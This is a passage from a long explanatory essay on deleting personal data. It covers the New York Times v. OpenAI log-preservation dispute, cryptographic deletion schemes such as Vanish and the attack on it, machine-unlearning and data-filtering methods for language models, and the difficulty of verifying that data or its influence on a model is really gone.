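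OpenAI called the judge's concern speculation. In a brief of 23 May, it argued that the order overrode the choices of people who had confided in ChatGPT about money, relationships and business plans, and that keeping everything would take months of engineering. It offered two random samples, one of chats it normally kept and one that also included chats it would normally delete, so that experts could compare them and test the judge's concern directly. According to OpenAI, the publishers refused. It also offered to keep particular users' chats if the publishers could show which users had obtained their articles. This was of little use to the publishers, who would have needed the logs to find those users.

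On 26 June, District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025) reports that he considered it a "permissible inference" that some users would delete chats because they were infringing copyright.

The two sides later agreed to end OpenAI's duty to keep new data. The Southern District of New York's *Order* (2025) of 9 October ended that duty as of 26 September, but OpenAI still had to keep the data it had already set aside, except for requests from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK. The law firm Duane Morris adds, in *New York Federal Court's OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights*, that a narrower duty continued for selected accounts.

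OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025) describes the data still under hold as dating from April to September 2025. The order came in May, but the data probably starts in April because OpenAI was supposed to erase deleted chats within 30 days, not immediately. A chat that a user deleted on 20 April could still have been in OpenAI's systems when the judge signed the order.

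### Handing over 20 million conversations

A legal hold only requires a company to keep data. Making the company give that data to an opponent requires a separate order, and the publishers sought one for logs that OpenAI had kept as part of its normal operations. They asked for 120 million chats from December 2022 to November 2024. OpenAI offered 20 million, with personal details removed, but later resisted handing over all 20 million.

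OpenAI's *Memorandum of Law* (2025) argued that disclosure on this scale was far out of proportion to the needs of the case. In a letter to the court, the publishers called the privacy argument a pretext (News Plaintiffs, 2025). Wang ordered OpenAI to produce the logs, and Stein upheld her decision on 5 January 2026. According to ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*, he found that she had adequately balanced users' privacy against the relevance of the logs. Data Privacy + Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) lists the three safeguards she relied on: reducing the number of logs from tens of billions to 20 million, removing identifying details, and a standing order limiting how the parties could use the evidence. She also accepted that chats containing none of the publishers' articles could be relevant to OpenAI's fair use defence.

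Identifying details proved hard to remove well. News Plaintiffs report that OpenAI first delivered the sample in December 2025 with more than 19 billion redactions made by an AI tool. At a hearing, Wang said this came to over a thousand redactions per log and called the data "unusable". OpenAI supplied a version with fewer redactions on 22 January. But if light redaction removed only the patient's name, an acquaintance could still identify her from her town, medication and secret seizure.

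In March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce 88 million more logs. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports that the logs predate a filter OpenAI introduced to stop ChatGPT repeating protected books and articles. They are valuable to the publishers because they show what the model produced without the filter. Whitford and Rubenfeld (2026), in *OpenAI must produce millions more ChatGPT conversations in US copyright cases*, describe the logs as anonymous and "recently discovered", and say the parties still had to discuss privacy terms for the handover.

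### The request for sanctions

On 9 July 2026, The New York Times, the Daily News and 15 other media organisations asked the court to punish OpenAI for withholding evidence, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. Their filing makes two main allegations, which OpenAI disputes.

The publishers first accuse OpenAI of destroying or hiding evidence. They say it deleted billions of consumer chats and nearly all its API logs, and that deletions continued after the May 2025 order. They also say it compressed tens of billions of chats, which made them unsearchable. As evidence, they point to the sample, in which OpenAI had to replace more than a million chats that had been deleted before delivery and another 731,402 because of a processing error. The publishers argue that the replacements left the sample with too few chats in which ChatGPT had looked up articles on the web.

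The second allegation is that OpenAI hid its ability to search. In September 2024, OpenAI told the court that it had no tools to search its training data efficiently. In May 2025, its employee Vincent Monaco stated under oath that the company's systems couldn't search a large set of logs for specific content. The publishers say his testimony in April 2026 showed otherwise, and that OpenAI had searched for their articles in an internal project called Giraffe. They also say OpenAI had a searchable set of 78 million de-identified chats. Most of the testimony is blacked out in the public version of the filing, so outsiders can't judge how directly it contradicts the earlier statements.

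OpenAI's spokesperson called the allegations "blatantly false" and an attempt to invade users' privacy, according to Associated Press' *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI* (2026). In its formal reply in August, the company said the publishers wanted to "rewrite history" and avoid having to prove their case. It also said it had spent hundreds of hours and millions of dollars on producing evidence, according to MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets' sanctions motion seeks to 'rewrite history'* (2026).

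Part of the disagreement may have arisen because OpenAI kept chats in several places. In its May 2025 brief, OpenAI disclosed that it could run simple text searches on the last 30 days of ChatGPT conversations, but said that such searches did not work on the full archive of more than 60 billion records, which it stored elsewhere in compressed form. Both statements could be true, but they would not excuse OpenAI if it also had a large, searchable collection and failed to mention it while the court was deciding how big a sample to order.

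The publishers want the judge to bar OpenAI from using the sample of 20 million chats and to tell the jury that the logs would have shown "substantial and systematic" copying. No ruling on the request has been reported. OpenAI was still relying on the sample in October 2026. PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026) reports that OpenAI's expert found 24 word-for-word outputs in the sample, or about one in 830,000 chats. In November, Hendrix's *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (2026) reported that Stein had not yet decided whether the training was fair use.

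### One log under two duties

A user in Lyon who deleted a chat in June 2025 could expect OpenAI to erase it within 30 days, and could also have invoked the GDPR. But the American court's order required OpenAI to keep the chat, and the company did so until the October agreement released European data. A chat that a user in Ohio deleted on the same day remained under the hold after the agreement.

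The GDPR doesn't clearly resolve this conflict. Its exception for legal obligations covers only those under EU or member-state law, so an American order doesn't qualify. The exception for legal claims might apply, but only to data necessary for the claim, and necessity is hard to show for billions of conversations nobody has read. But a court must decide what to keep before anyone knows what is relevant, and erasure can't be undone.

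An engineer can reduce the damage by moving chats under a legal hold to a separate store, as OpenAI says it did. Only a small, audited legal and security team can open it, and the company may use the data only to meet its legal obligations. The chat looks deleted to the user, but the company can't physically delete it until the court allows it. As with a tombstone, the data still has to be removed later, so the company needs a list of postponed deletions and a procedure for carrying them out when the hold ends. The user can't know when that will be, and the lawsuit is still going on more than a year after the duty to keep new data ended.

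### Contracts under which no log exists

The surest protection against a hold is never to store the conversation. OpenAI sells some business customers "zero data retention", under which its API processes a prompt, returns an answer and logs neither. The May 2025 order didn't affect these customers, because it applied to logs that OpenAI would otherwise delete, and OpenAI kept no logs of their conversations.

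ChatGPT Enterprise chats were also outside the order, but only because the court excluded them. OpenAI does store them, so a later order could include them, whereas no order can recover a conversation that nobody recorded. OpenAI normally keeps ChatGPT's "temporary" chats for up to 30 days, so the order covered them.

OpenAI's brief points out that when the Times itself became a customer in June 2023, its contract stopped OpenAI from logging or keeping some of the newspaper's conversations.

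Under zero retention, the provider has no log, so it can't investigate misuse or find out why the model gave a harmful answer, and a customer who loses a conversation can't get it back. Zero retention also applies only to the provider. If the business that built the chatbot keeps its own copy, a court can order the business to preserve it.

### From a chat to a training set

If a user's settings allow it, a chatbot company can use their conversations to train its next model. The company copies each chat from its log, removes names and other identifying details, filters it and adds it to a training set. People may read the chat during this process. In September 2026, two ChatGPT users filed a proposed class action alleging that OpenAI lets outside companies review millions of chats without users' consent, according to Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*.

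What deletion achieves depends on how far the chat has got:

| When the user deletes the chat | What deletion can remove |
|---|---|
| Before the company copies it | The only copy, once any legal hold ends |
| After copying, while the copy still names the account | The log entry, and the copy if the company traces it |
| After the company has de-identified the copy | The log entry, but probably not the copy |
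| After training | The same stored copies as before, but nothing in the model |

De-identification protects users from anyone who reads the training set, but it also removes the link needed to find their data and delete it later. OpenAI's 30-day rule doesn't cover chats it has already de-identified and separated from the account, according to its help pages. In 2025, according to the privacy notice for its Gemini chatbot, Google similarly kept human-reviewed chats for up to three years, separate from the user's account, even if the user deleted the originals.

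OpenAI's retention rules cover when a chat leaves its systems but not models already trained on it. Anthropic was more explicit when it changed its consumer terms in August 2025. It would keep chats for up to five years if users allowed training on them, and for the existing 30 days otherwise. It promised not to use deleted chats in future training. If a user withdrew permission, earlier chats would remain part of models already trained and training runs already under way.

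That is an accurate description of what current technology allows, so the choice before training matters much more than the delete button afterwards. The patient never gets that choice, because her details are in a stranger's conversation and the stranger controls the settings. She can ask the provider to erase what it holds about her, but it would have to find her story among billions of chats without an account to look under. If OpenAI described its archive correctly, it had no practical way to run such a search in 2025.

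## Building systems so that data can be deleted

The forum and the AI developer have both had to delete the epilepsy patient's post from systems not designed for deletion. Engineers can instead plan for deletion before they store anything. A 1996 design lets a company delete a file from its backup tapes without touching the tapes.

### Destroying the key instead of the data

*A Revocable Backup System* (Boneh and Lipton, 1996) describes a system that encrypts each file with its own random key before copying it to tape, and keeps the keys in a separate file on the computer. To delete a user's file, the system erases its key, which makes every copy on every tape unreadable, including copies the operator has forgotten. The forum would overwrite one key of perhaps 32 bytes instead of spending hours rewriting its backups.

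Keys can also expire on a schedule. A user might give a document a new key every month and tell the system to keep 12 old ones. The system then discards the oldest key each month, so backups more than a year old become unreadable.

The difficult part is backing up the keys. Without the key-file, a disk crash would make every tape useless, but a plain copy of it on tape would preserve every key that users later delete. Boneh and Lipton therefore encrypt the key-file with a master key, which they replace at every backup and never write to tape in readable form. For the patient's post, this would work as follows:

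1. On Monday night, the system writes the encrypted post to tape, along with the key-file, which it encrypts with Monday's master key.
2. On Tuesday, the forum erases the post's key from its disk. Monday's tape still contains a copy of that key, which anyone with Monday's master key can read.
3. On Tuesday night, the system creates a new master key and backs up the key-file without the post's key. The operator destroys Monday's master key, and nobody can decrypt the post from any tape.

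With daily backups, deletion takes at most 24 hours. The operator can write each master key on paper and destroy the previous one, or use an outside server that discards its old keys every day.

### How key destruction fails

In October 1996, Tim May objected on the Cypherpunks mailing list: "Given that keys = data, this just transfers the problem". He expected internet providers to back up the disk with the keys. The changing master key protects against the system's own backups, but not against an administrator who separately copies the whole disk. Perlman also warns in *File System Design with Assured Delete* that it is hard to keep keys safe for a time and then reliably destroy every copy. She proposes leaving the expiring keys with an outside service that needs only minimal trust.

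Boneh and Lipton's design has two gaps. If a user moves or copies a protected file, the new file has no entry in the key-file, so the next backup stores it unencrypted. An operator can also shorten the key-file by removing the keys of old files that are no longer on the disk. The system then writes those keys to tape unencrypted, and nobody can revoke the backups of those files. Boneh and Lipton consider this acceptable because the files are old. Shortening the key-file this way would be a bad mistake for the forum, because a post that has disappeared from the site may be one whose backups should become unreadable.

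Destroying a key also leaves unencrypted copies intact. The forum has to decrypt the patient's post to show it to anyone, and readable copies may then remain in caches, browsers and the web crawl.

The last problem is that posts can share a key, and the same text can appear in more than one post. If the forum encrypts each night's backup with a single key, it can't delete one post without deleting everyone's posts from that night. It needs a key for each post, which is practical, since ten million 32-byte keys take up 320 megabytes. But if another member quotes the patient, the quotation is encrypted with the key to that member's post, so destroying the key to the patient's post doesn't delete it.

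### Vanish and the network that remembered

In *Vanish*, Geambasu, Kohno and colleagues (2009) tried to make encryption keys disappear without relying on anyone to delete them. They avoided depending on a trusted company partly because the encrypted email service Hushmail had given the US government the plain text of users' messages.

Vanish encrypts a message with a random key, splits the key into fragments and deletes its own copy. By default, it makes ten fragments, any seven of which can rebuild the key, while six reveal nothing about it. Vanish scatters the fragments over Vuze, a public network of about a million computers that people used to share files. Vuze's computers discard stored entries after eight hours, so the key disappears even if the sender, the recipient and their email providers do nothing.

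Splitting the key also makes the timing more reliable. When Geambasu and colleagues stored a key whole, about 1% of messages became unreadable too early and about 5% lasted well beyond eight hours. When they split it into 50 fragments, 45 of which were needed to rebuild it, each problem affected fewer than one message in 1,000.

The design can't stop a recipient from saving the decrypted message. It also depends on nobody recording most of the network's contents before they expire. Geambasu and colleagues estimated that recording that much would cost an attacker over $860,000 a year.

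Two groups of researchers independently found much cheaper attacks. Their joint paper, *Defeating Vanish with Low-Cost Sybil Attacks Against Large DHTs* (2010), describes how Wolchok, Hofmann and colleagues joined Vuze under a huge number of false identities. Vuze protects entries against loss by copying them to as many as 20 computers, and it sends copies to newcomers immediately. The attackers' software therefore needed to stay at each place in the network for only three minutes before moving on. During the eight hours a fragment lasted, one program could appear in 160 places.

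In one trial, ten small rented servers collected 99.4% of 1,650 test fragments. An attacker doesn't even need that many. If he has recorded each fragment with probability p, his chance of recovering a message is

Pr[recovery] = Σ C(10, i) · pⁱ · (1 − p)^(10−i), summed from i = 7 to 10

where C(10, i) is the number of ways to choose i fragments from ten. With half the fragments he can read 17% of messages, and with 90% he can read almost 99%. Wolchok and colleagues put the cost of recovering 99% of messages at about $5,900 a year. With the stricter 45-of-50 setting it rose only to about $9,000.

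The original estimate was wrong for several reasons. Geambasu and colleagues had tested attacks on a private network of 8,000 nodes and scaled up the result. They assumed that every false identity had to run all the time, using software that needed a lot of memory. They also calculated the cost of recovering only 25% of messages. Recovering 90% took only 53% more identities, so the 25% figure could make fuller recovery seem far more expensive than it was.

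The Vanish team soon responded, reporting in slides from the University of Washington that new defences had "raised attack bar by two orders of magnitude". If that refers to cost, an attack would again cost several hundred thousand dollars a year. But Wolchok and colleagues' deeper objection still applies. Vanish relied on Vuze to delete data, but Vuze's developers had designed it to keep many copies of entries so that they would survive when computers left the network.

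### Why a model has no key for one post

Key destruction does work for a whole model. A developer can encrypt each archived checkpoint with its own key and destroy that key when the checkpoint is due for deletion, which makes the checkpoint and its backups unreadable.

Deleting a post's encryption key doesn't remove the post's influence from a model trained on it. The developer must decrypt the post to train on it, and training spreads its influence over weights that also hold everything else the model learned, as if everyone's data were encrypted with the same key. The closest equivalent to separate keys is to control which parts of the model each post influences, which the developer has to do before or during training.

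### Training separate models on shards

SISA training, which Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues proposed in *Machine Unlearning* (2021), confines each record to one part of a larger system. The letters stand for four steps:

- Sharded: the developer divides the training data at random into, for example, 20 shards.
- Isolated: each shard trains its own model, and the models exchange nothing.
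- Sliced: the developer adds each shard's data a slice at a time and saves a checkpoint before every new slice.
- Aggregated: all the models answer each question, and the system takes a vote or averages their predictions.

To delete a record, the developer takes the one model trained on it, goes back to the last checkpoint made before the record's slice was added, and retrains from there without the record. The other 19 models were not trained on it. This is exact unlearning, provided the developer also deletes the old checkpoints made after the record was added.

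Slicing makes retraining at most 1.5 times faster on average, so most of the saving comes from the shards. With 20 of them, one deletion means retraining 5% of the system. But several deletions usually fall in different shards. If the developer processes K random deletions together, the expected number of shards to retrain is

S · (1 − (1 − 1/S)^K)

where S is the number of shards and (1 − 1/S)^K is the chance that all the deletions miss a particular shard. For 20 shards:

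| Deletions in one batch | Shards to retrain, on average | Share of the system |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 5% |
| 10 | 8.0 | 40% |
| 20 | 12.8 | 64% |
| 50 | 18.5 | 92% |

Bourtoule and colleagues found that the benefit of sharding disappears at about three requests per shard. They considered this acceptable because, according to a study they cite, requests under the right to be forgotten affect only about one record in a million. But at that rate, a developer with a training set of a billion documents would receive about 1,000 requests. If the developer handled them together, sharding would help only with more than 333 shards. Each would hold at most about three million documents, which is very few for training a language model.

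Models trained on smaller shards are less accurate. On two simple tasks, SISA with 20 shards and 50 slices made retraining 4.63 times faster for shopping records and 2.45 times faster for photographs of house numbers, while lowering accuracy by less than two percentage points. On ImageNet, a collection of 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 categories, the same set-up made retraining only 1.36 times faster for 39 deletion requests, and the right category was among the system's top five guesses 19.45 percentage points less often. Using more than 20 shards lowered accuracy by more than five points even on the simple tasks.

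Starting from a model already trained on public data greatly reduced the loss of accuracy. With ten shards, the loss on another image task fell to about four percentage points for the top guess and less than one for the top five. But this makes only the later training easy to undo. The patient's post came from a public crawl, so it would be in the starting model.

A company could also put people who are likely to request deletion in the same small shards, so that their requests affect fewer models. Bourtoule and colleagues warn that this may make predictions less fair, since the people a model treats badly may be the most likely to request deletion.

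SISA's guarantee also requires that people not choose their deletions in response to the model, according to *Adaptive Machine Unlearning* (2021). The patient, however, might ask for deletion because a chatbot repeated her story. The paper shows how to extend the guarantee to such requests if the developer selects the records for each shard independently, so that a record can be in more than one.

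### Leaving data out before training

Deleting a post is easiest before a model is trained on it. If the patient's request arrives by then, the developer only has to remove her post and any copies it can find. Researchers have studied the harder task of keeping a whole subject out of a model and making sure it stays out.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens and tried to keep out knowledge that could help someone make biological weapons. Their software passed any document with at least two suspicious terms to a small AI classifier. The filtering used less than 1% of the computation needed for training. For the main part of the training data, they skipped the classifier and removed every document with at least two such terms, about 8% of the total.

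The filtered models showed no loss of unrelated abilities. They also resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of the excluded material, more than ten times what safeguards added after training could withstand. Filtering worked much better than unlearning methods that adjust a finished model because the filtered models had no suppressed knowledge to revive.

Removing whole documents also discards harmless text. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) instead removed individual tokens, using medicine as the unwanted subject and training models with up to 1.8 billion weights. On medical text, their largest filtered model did only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computation. With document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30. Even small amounts of leftover text can matter. The early language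 model GPT-2 learned some French from phrases quoted in English documents.

A token filter could cut the patient's sentence out of another member's reply and keep the rest. But these filters detect topics rather than particular people, so the developer would still have to find each quotation and retelling to remove everything about her. Removing all text about epilepsy instead would make the model much less useful to other patients. Filtering also doesn't help with a request that arrives after training, unless the developer retrains the model.

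### Weights that a developer can remove

Gradient routing, which Alex Cloud and other researchers introduced in 2024, reserves some of a model's weights for an unwanted subject. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, developed a version they call selective gradient masking. They divide the weights θ into θ_forget, the reserved part, and θ_retain, the rest. What happens in a training step depends on the text:

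- If the text is about the unwanted subject, the step changes only θ_forget.
- If the text is known to be about something else, the software sets θ_forget to zero for that step, so that θ_retain learns to work alone.
- If the text has no label, the step changes all the weights as usual.

After training, the developer permanently sets θ_forget to zero. The developer chose in advance where to put the knowledge, so they don't have to search for it as they would in ordinary unlearning.

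Shilov and colleagues trained a model with 254 million weights on English Wikipedia and removed biology this way. The method made learning about everything else 5–6% less efficient. Restoring the biology took 350 steps of further training, compared with 50 for a model treated with the unlearning method RMU. Filtering out biology along with medicine, chemistry and earth science also made biology take 350 steps to restore, but it sacrificed those neighbouring subjects.

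The method's main advantage over filtering is that it still works when some text is missed. In a smaller model trained on English and Spanish stories, the researchers left 144 million Spanish tokens unlabelled. After removal, the model performed only as well in Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens. Once the reserved weights have begun to specialise in Spanish, unlabelled Spanish text mostly changes those weights too. This could help where nobody can find every copy of a text, although a language is far easier to distinguish from other text than one woman's story is.

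*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to give each of several subjects its own removable module in a model. In a model with 800 million weights, the modules covered virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. A provider can switch the modules on for some users and off for others. The method needs one training run, while filtering the training data would require five. In models with up to 5 billion weights, the results were close to those of filtering.

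It is unclear whether each person could have their own module. In Roland and colleagues' 800-million-weight model, each module had 49.2 million weights, so modules of that size for a million people would take 49 trillion. One person's posts would need far fewer weights, but the researchers tried at most 20 modules, in a small model trained on children's stories. Removing a module also doesn't remove what the rest of the model can work out. With the module for one story topic switched off, the model still wrote about that topic as well as an ordinary model that had received 61% of the training. Filtering the topic out of the training data gave a similar figure, 65%.

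Shilov and colleagues mention a 2025 method by Ghosal and others that aims to confine the memorisation of individual examples. That is closer to what the patient needs than removing a subject. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) reports the largest experiments with gradient routing, on models with up to 32 billion weights. But the removable weights were in adapters on top of a finished model, so deleting them could remove only what the later training had added.

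### Learning from fewer records, or less from each

Some simpler models can depend on only a small part of their training data. Suppose the forum trains a spam filter that draws a boundary between spam and ordinary posts. In one common type of filter, only the posts nearest the boundary determine its position. If there are 2,000 such posts out of 100,000, the forum can train on those and keep no copy of the other 98,000 for this purpose. When someone asks to delete one of the 98,000, the filter doesn't have to change.

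Lu, Sekhari and Sridharan (2025), in *System-Aware Unlearning Algorithms*, build a definition of unlearning on this idea. If unlearning has to match retraining on all the remaining data, even a simple classifier may have to store its whole dataset in order to delete records exactly, so a company would have to keep everyone's data in case one person wanted to leave. Lu and colleagues instead ask what an attacker could learn from everything the system still stores after a deletion. For exact unlearning, they require

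Pr[I(S, U) ∈ F] = Pr[I(S′∖U, ∅) ∈ F], for every F

After a deletion, everything the system stores, including the model, must be as if the system had trained only on what remains of a smaller dataset chosen before anyone requested deletion. Lu and colleagues prove that these remaining records reveal no more about the deleted ones than the rest of the full dataset would.

The mathematical analysis of this approach covers classifiers. Language models are less promising candidates because every passage they train on adjusts the weights, and no small subset of the training data is known to produce the same model. Still, the principle resembles zero data retention for chat logs, where a company has nothing to delete because it never kept the logs.

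Differential privacy takes a different approach. It lets a model learn from everyone but limits how much any one record can affect the result. Developers usually achieve this by capping each example's effect on a training step and adding random noise. In its basic form, it guarantees that

Pr[A(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[A(D′) ∈ S]

for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record. Here A is the training procedure and S any set of possible models. This looks like the formula for approximate unlearning, but it applies from the start, before anyone has asked for a deletion.

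With ε = 0.1, training on the patient's post could make a model at most about 1.1 times as likely to complete her sentence. But the guarantee covers only one record, so if the training set contains 20 copies of her post, the limit rises to e^(20ε), or about 7.4 times.

Bourtoule and colleagues argue that differential privacy is no substitute for unlearning, because a deleted record should have no influence at all. That would require ε = 0, and then the model couldn't learn anything. If changing one record never affected the distribution of models, a developer could replace every record, one at a time, and still get the same distribution. A smaller ε generally requires more noise, which makes the model less accurate.

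They are right about deletion in the strict sense. But a small enough influence on the model might still give the patient much of what she wants, because her story would be hard to extract. It could also help a developer argue that the model is anonymous under the EDPB's test, which requires the risk of extraction to be insignificant.

### Keeping facts outside the model

A chatbot can use a fact that isn't stored in its weights. O'Brien and colleagues asked their filtered models 1,000 questions about the biology left out of their training. The models did well when given the abstract that contained each answer.

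O'Brien and colleagues saw this as a weakness, because anyone can give a model a dangerous text. But they also pointed out that a company could make use of it by keeping sensitive knowledge in a database that only trusted users' chatbots can search. This arrangement also makes deletion easier, because the model can no longer look up a document once the company removes it from the database.

The company has to pay for a search with each question, and the chatbot can't use passages the search fails to find. The experiment didn't test the search, because the researchers gave the models the right passage. Deletion fails if the model trained on the same document, or if the search index keeps entries after marking them as deleted.

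Suppose the forum wants to offer a chatbot that answers questions from members' posts. It could fine-tune a model on the posts, but then it would have to retrain whenever someone deleted one. It could instead use a model that was never trained on the posts and looks them up when answering. The forum can then encrypt each post with a separate key, as Boneh and Lipton did with files. To delete the patient's post, it destroys the key and removes the post's embedding from the index, along with any saved answers that used the post. The embedding must be removed because software can partly reconstruct the text from it without the key.

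## Checking that data is gone

The forum can tell the patient that it has destroyed the key to her post and removed the embedding from its index, but she can't check, because a deleted post and a hidden one look the same from the outside. Researchers who have examined supposedly erased storage have often found the data still there.

### Erased drives that still held data

In August 1998, Simson Garfinkel bought ten used computers from a shop. Garfinkel (2004) writes in *Remembrance of Data Passed* that they held, among other things, a law firm's client documents and a database of mental health patients. He and Abhi Shelat, a fellow MIT graduate student, later bought 158 used disk drives for less than $1,000. MIT News' *MIT researchers uncover mountains of private data on discarded computers* (2003) reports that 129 of them worked and only 12 had been properly wiped. The previous owners of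 28 drives had made little or no attempt to erase anything. CBS News adds that 49 drives contained significant personal information, including medical correspondence.

Many of the other owners had tried to erase their data, and had formatted about 60% of the drives. But the Windows format command mostly reads each block to check that it still works. On a 10-gigabyte drive, it wrote to only 0.11% of the sectors. One formatted drive still held more than 5,000 credit card numbers. Formatting was logical deletion applied to a whole disk, and the remedy was to overwrite every block.

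That remedy became unreliable when computers moved to flash storage. A flash chip can't change a small piece of data in place, because it can only erase large blocks at once. Instead, the drive writes the new version elsewhere, updates an internal map and leaves the old version until it erases the block. Cassandra treats its data files in much the same way, but a database operator can force a merge. Ordinary software can't address the old copies on a flash drive.

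In *Reliably Erasing Data From Flash-Based Solid State Drives* (2011), Wei, Grupp and colleagues saved 1,000 small files on a solid-state drive, took it apart and found up to 16 outdated copies of some files. They then filled 12 drives with a recognisable pattern, erased the drives, and read the chips directly with equipment that cost $1,000 to build.

Eight of the drives reported that they supported the standard erase command. One of these encrypted its data, so the researchers couldn't tell whether the command had worked. Of the other seven, only four erased everything reliably. Two had a bug that made the command fail unless someone had recently reset the drive, but they reported the failure. The last drive reported success but had erased nothing, and a computer could still open its files.

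Overwriting a whole drive twice usually worked, although one drive still had about 1% of its data after 20 passes. None of the 13 published methods tested for overwriting a single file worked reliably, and in the worst case, on a USB drive, about 85% of the file survived. Exposing flash chips to a magnetic field that can wipe a hard disk removed none of their data.

The encrypted drive could erase itself in under a second by deleting its key, but the deletion is hard to verify. Anyone who takes the drive apart sees only scrambled data, whether or not a copy of the key survives. Wei and colleagues describe a design that deletes the key and then erases every block, so an inspector can at least check that the blocks were erased.

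Twelve drives from 2011 are little guide to how often today's drives fail, but the test does show that a device's own report of success is weak evidence. Official guidance now reflects this. The US standards agency NIST replaced its 2014 advice with a new edition of *Guidelines for Media Sanitization* (Chandramouli and Hibbard, 2025). NIST defines sanitisation as making access to the data "infeasible for a given level of effort", so the standard depends on who might try to recover it. In the new edition, NIST asks organisations to set up a sanitisation programme suited to the sensitivity of their data, and refers them to current technical standards for the methods.

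Blancco, which sells erasure software, explains that the guidance also distinguishes verification, which confirms that the erase operation finished, from validation, which confirms that the data are effectively gone. The drive that reported success and erased nothing might have passed verification, but validation would have detected the remaining data.

### Certificates and questionnaires

People outside an organisation usually can't inspect its drives, so they rely on what it tells them. In 2015, Facebook learned that the developer of a personality quiz had passed its users' data to Cambridge Analytica. Facebook demanded that those involved delete the data and certify that they had. It received the certificates and relied on them without inspecting Cambridge Analytica's computers. In March 2018, Facebook suspended Cambridge Analytica after hearing that some of the data still existed. Cambridge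 Analytica insisted that it had deleted everything.

An assurance can also be wrong when nobody has an obvious reason to lie. Until 2010, Google's Street View cars recorded data from unprotected wireless networks while photographing streets. Google told the British regulator that it had deleted the British data. In July 2012, it admitted that it still had some, which it had found while manually inspecting thousands of disks. A deletion certificate is reliable only if the inventory of stored data behind it is complete, and Google's was not.

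Regulators face the same problem on a larger scale. In 2025, 32 European authorities examined how organisations handle erasure requests. The EDPB reports that they contacted 7,943 organisations and 764 answered a questionnaire. Nine authorities opened or continued formal investigations, while the other 23 began by gathering facts. The authorities that opened new investigations audited between three and nine organisations each.

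About two thirds of the authorities rated compliance as "average". Compliance among organisations in general is probably worse, because most of those contacted never replied. Four of the authorities that had written to the most organisations got answers from between 0.6% and 14% of them. Possible reasons, according to the EDPB, include a lack of staff, having no procedure to describe, and fear that an answer might lead to an investigation. Public bodies supplied 431 of the 764 answers, and most respondents had received no erasure requests in the past two years. Many were therefore describing how they would handle a request, without any experience of handling one.

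Some organisations anonymise data instead of deleting them, often to keep them for statistics. This is acceptable if nobody can identify the people any more, but several authorities found organisations that had only replaced names with codes or masked part of a record. The forum would have made the same mistake if it had changed the patient's name to "Member 4417" but kept her town, her medication and the seizure she had kept secret. Some medium-sized organisations used strong methods, while some large ones used weak masking. Other organisations closed a user's account but kept the data, believing that they had complied.

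A questionnaire can reveal such misunderstandings, because an organisation that misunderstands anonymisation will describe its method openly, but not a forgotten disk or a faulty erase command. Only some authorities asked for internal documents to compare with the answers, and a few let organisations reply anonymously. The EDPB advises organisations to verify each erasure and be able to demonstrate it. It praises two practices that go further than a written policy: software that automatically records each deletion, and fake requests that test whether staff follow the procedure.

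### Testing a model for one example

An inspector can search a drive for the patient's words, but a model's weights contain no words to search for. A researcher therefore has to infer from the model's behaviour whether it trained on the patient's post, which is called membership inference.

In its simplest form, the test relies on the fact that models tend to make smaller errors on text they have trained on. The researcher sets a threshold τ and concludes that the post x was in the training data if

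ℓ(x; θ) < τ

where ℓ is the model's error on the post and θ stands for its weights. The test makes two kinds of mistake. It raises a false alarm when the model predicts an unseen post well, perhaps because the post is full of common phrases. It misses a post when the model trained on it but barely learned from it. A higher threshold reduces the misses and adds false alarms.

Suppose a developer says it has removed 1,000 posts, but 100 of them are still there. An auditor's test detects 60% of the remaining posts and raises a false alarm for 10% of the deleted ones. It flags 60 posts correctly and 90 wrongly, and misses 40. The auditor can conclude that something is wrong, because a complete removal would have produced only about 100 flags instead of 150. But if the patient's post is among those flagged, the chance that it is still there is only 40%. The test is much better at checking a large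 batch of deletions than at determining whether one person's post is gone.

To measure the rate of false alarms, the auditor also needs similar posts that the model has certainly never seen. These are hard to find for a model trained on much of the web. Even a correct alarm may be misleading, because the model could have learned the patient's sentence from somebody who quoted her.

A negative result is poor evidence of removal, partly because the test hardly works on some models. In *Reconstruction Attacks on Machine Unlearning*, Bertran, Tang and colleagues (2024) tried advanced versions of it on simple models trained on tables of data, such as one that predicts people's incomes, and did little better than guessing. A developer can also make a model pass by pushing the probability of the patient's sentence very low, as gradient ascent does, although other tests may still recover the information.

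### The same weights with or without a post

Better tests wouldn't completely solve this problem. Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) argue in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* that nobody can prove an example was removed by inspecting the model's weights, because a developer could have reached the same weights by training with or without that example.

Each training step usually uses a small batch of examples and moves the weights by the average of the changes computed from each example. Different batches with the same average therefore produce the same step. In a model with a single weight, for example, a batch might contain the patient's post, which would raise the weight by 4, and another post, which would raise it by 2, so the step raises it by 3. Two different posts that would raise the weight by 1 and 5 produce the same step. A real model has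 far too many weights for such a simple match, but a developer with a large dataset can look for a batch that comes very close. Thudi and colleagues proved that such substitutes exist under realistic assumptions and found them for standard models that sort examples into categories.

Suppose the developer can replace every batch that contained the patient's post. Then a training run that never used her post could have produced the weights the developer already has. If unlearning only requires weights that could have come from such a run, the developer has met the requirement without changing anything. Thudi and colleagues conclude that this kind of definition contradicts itself.

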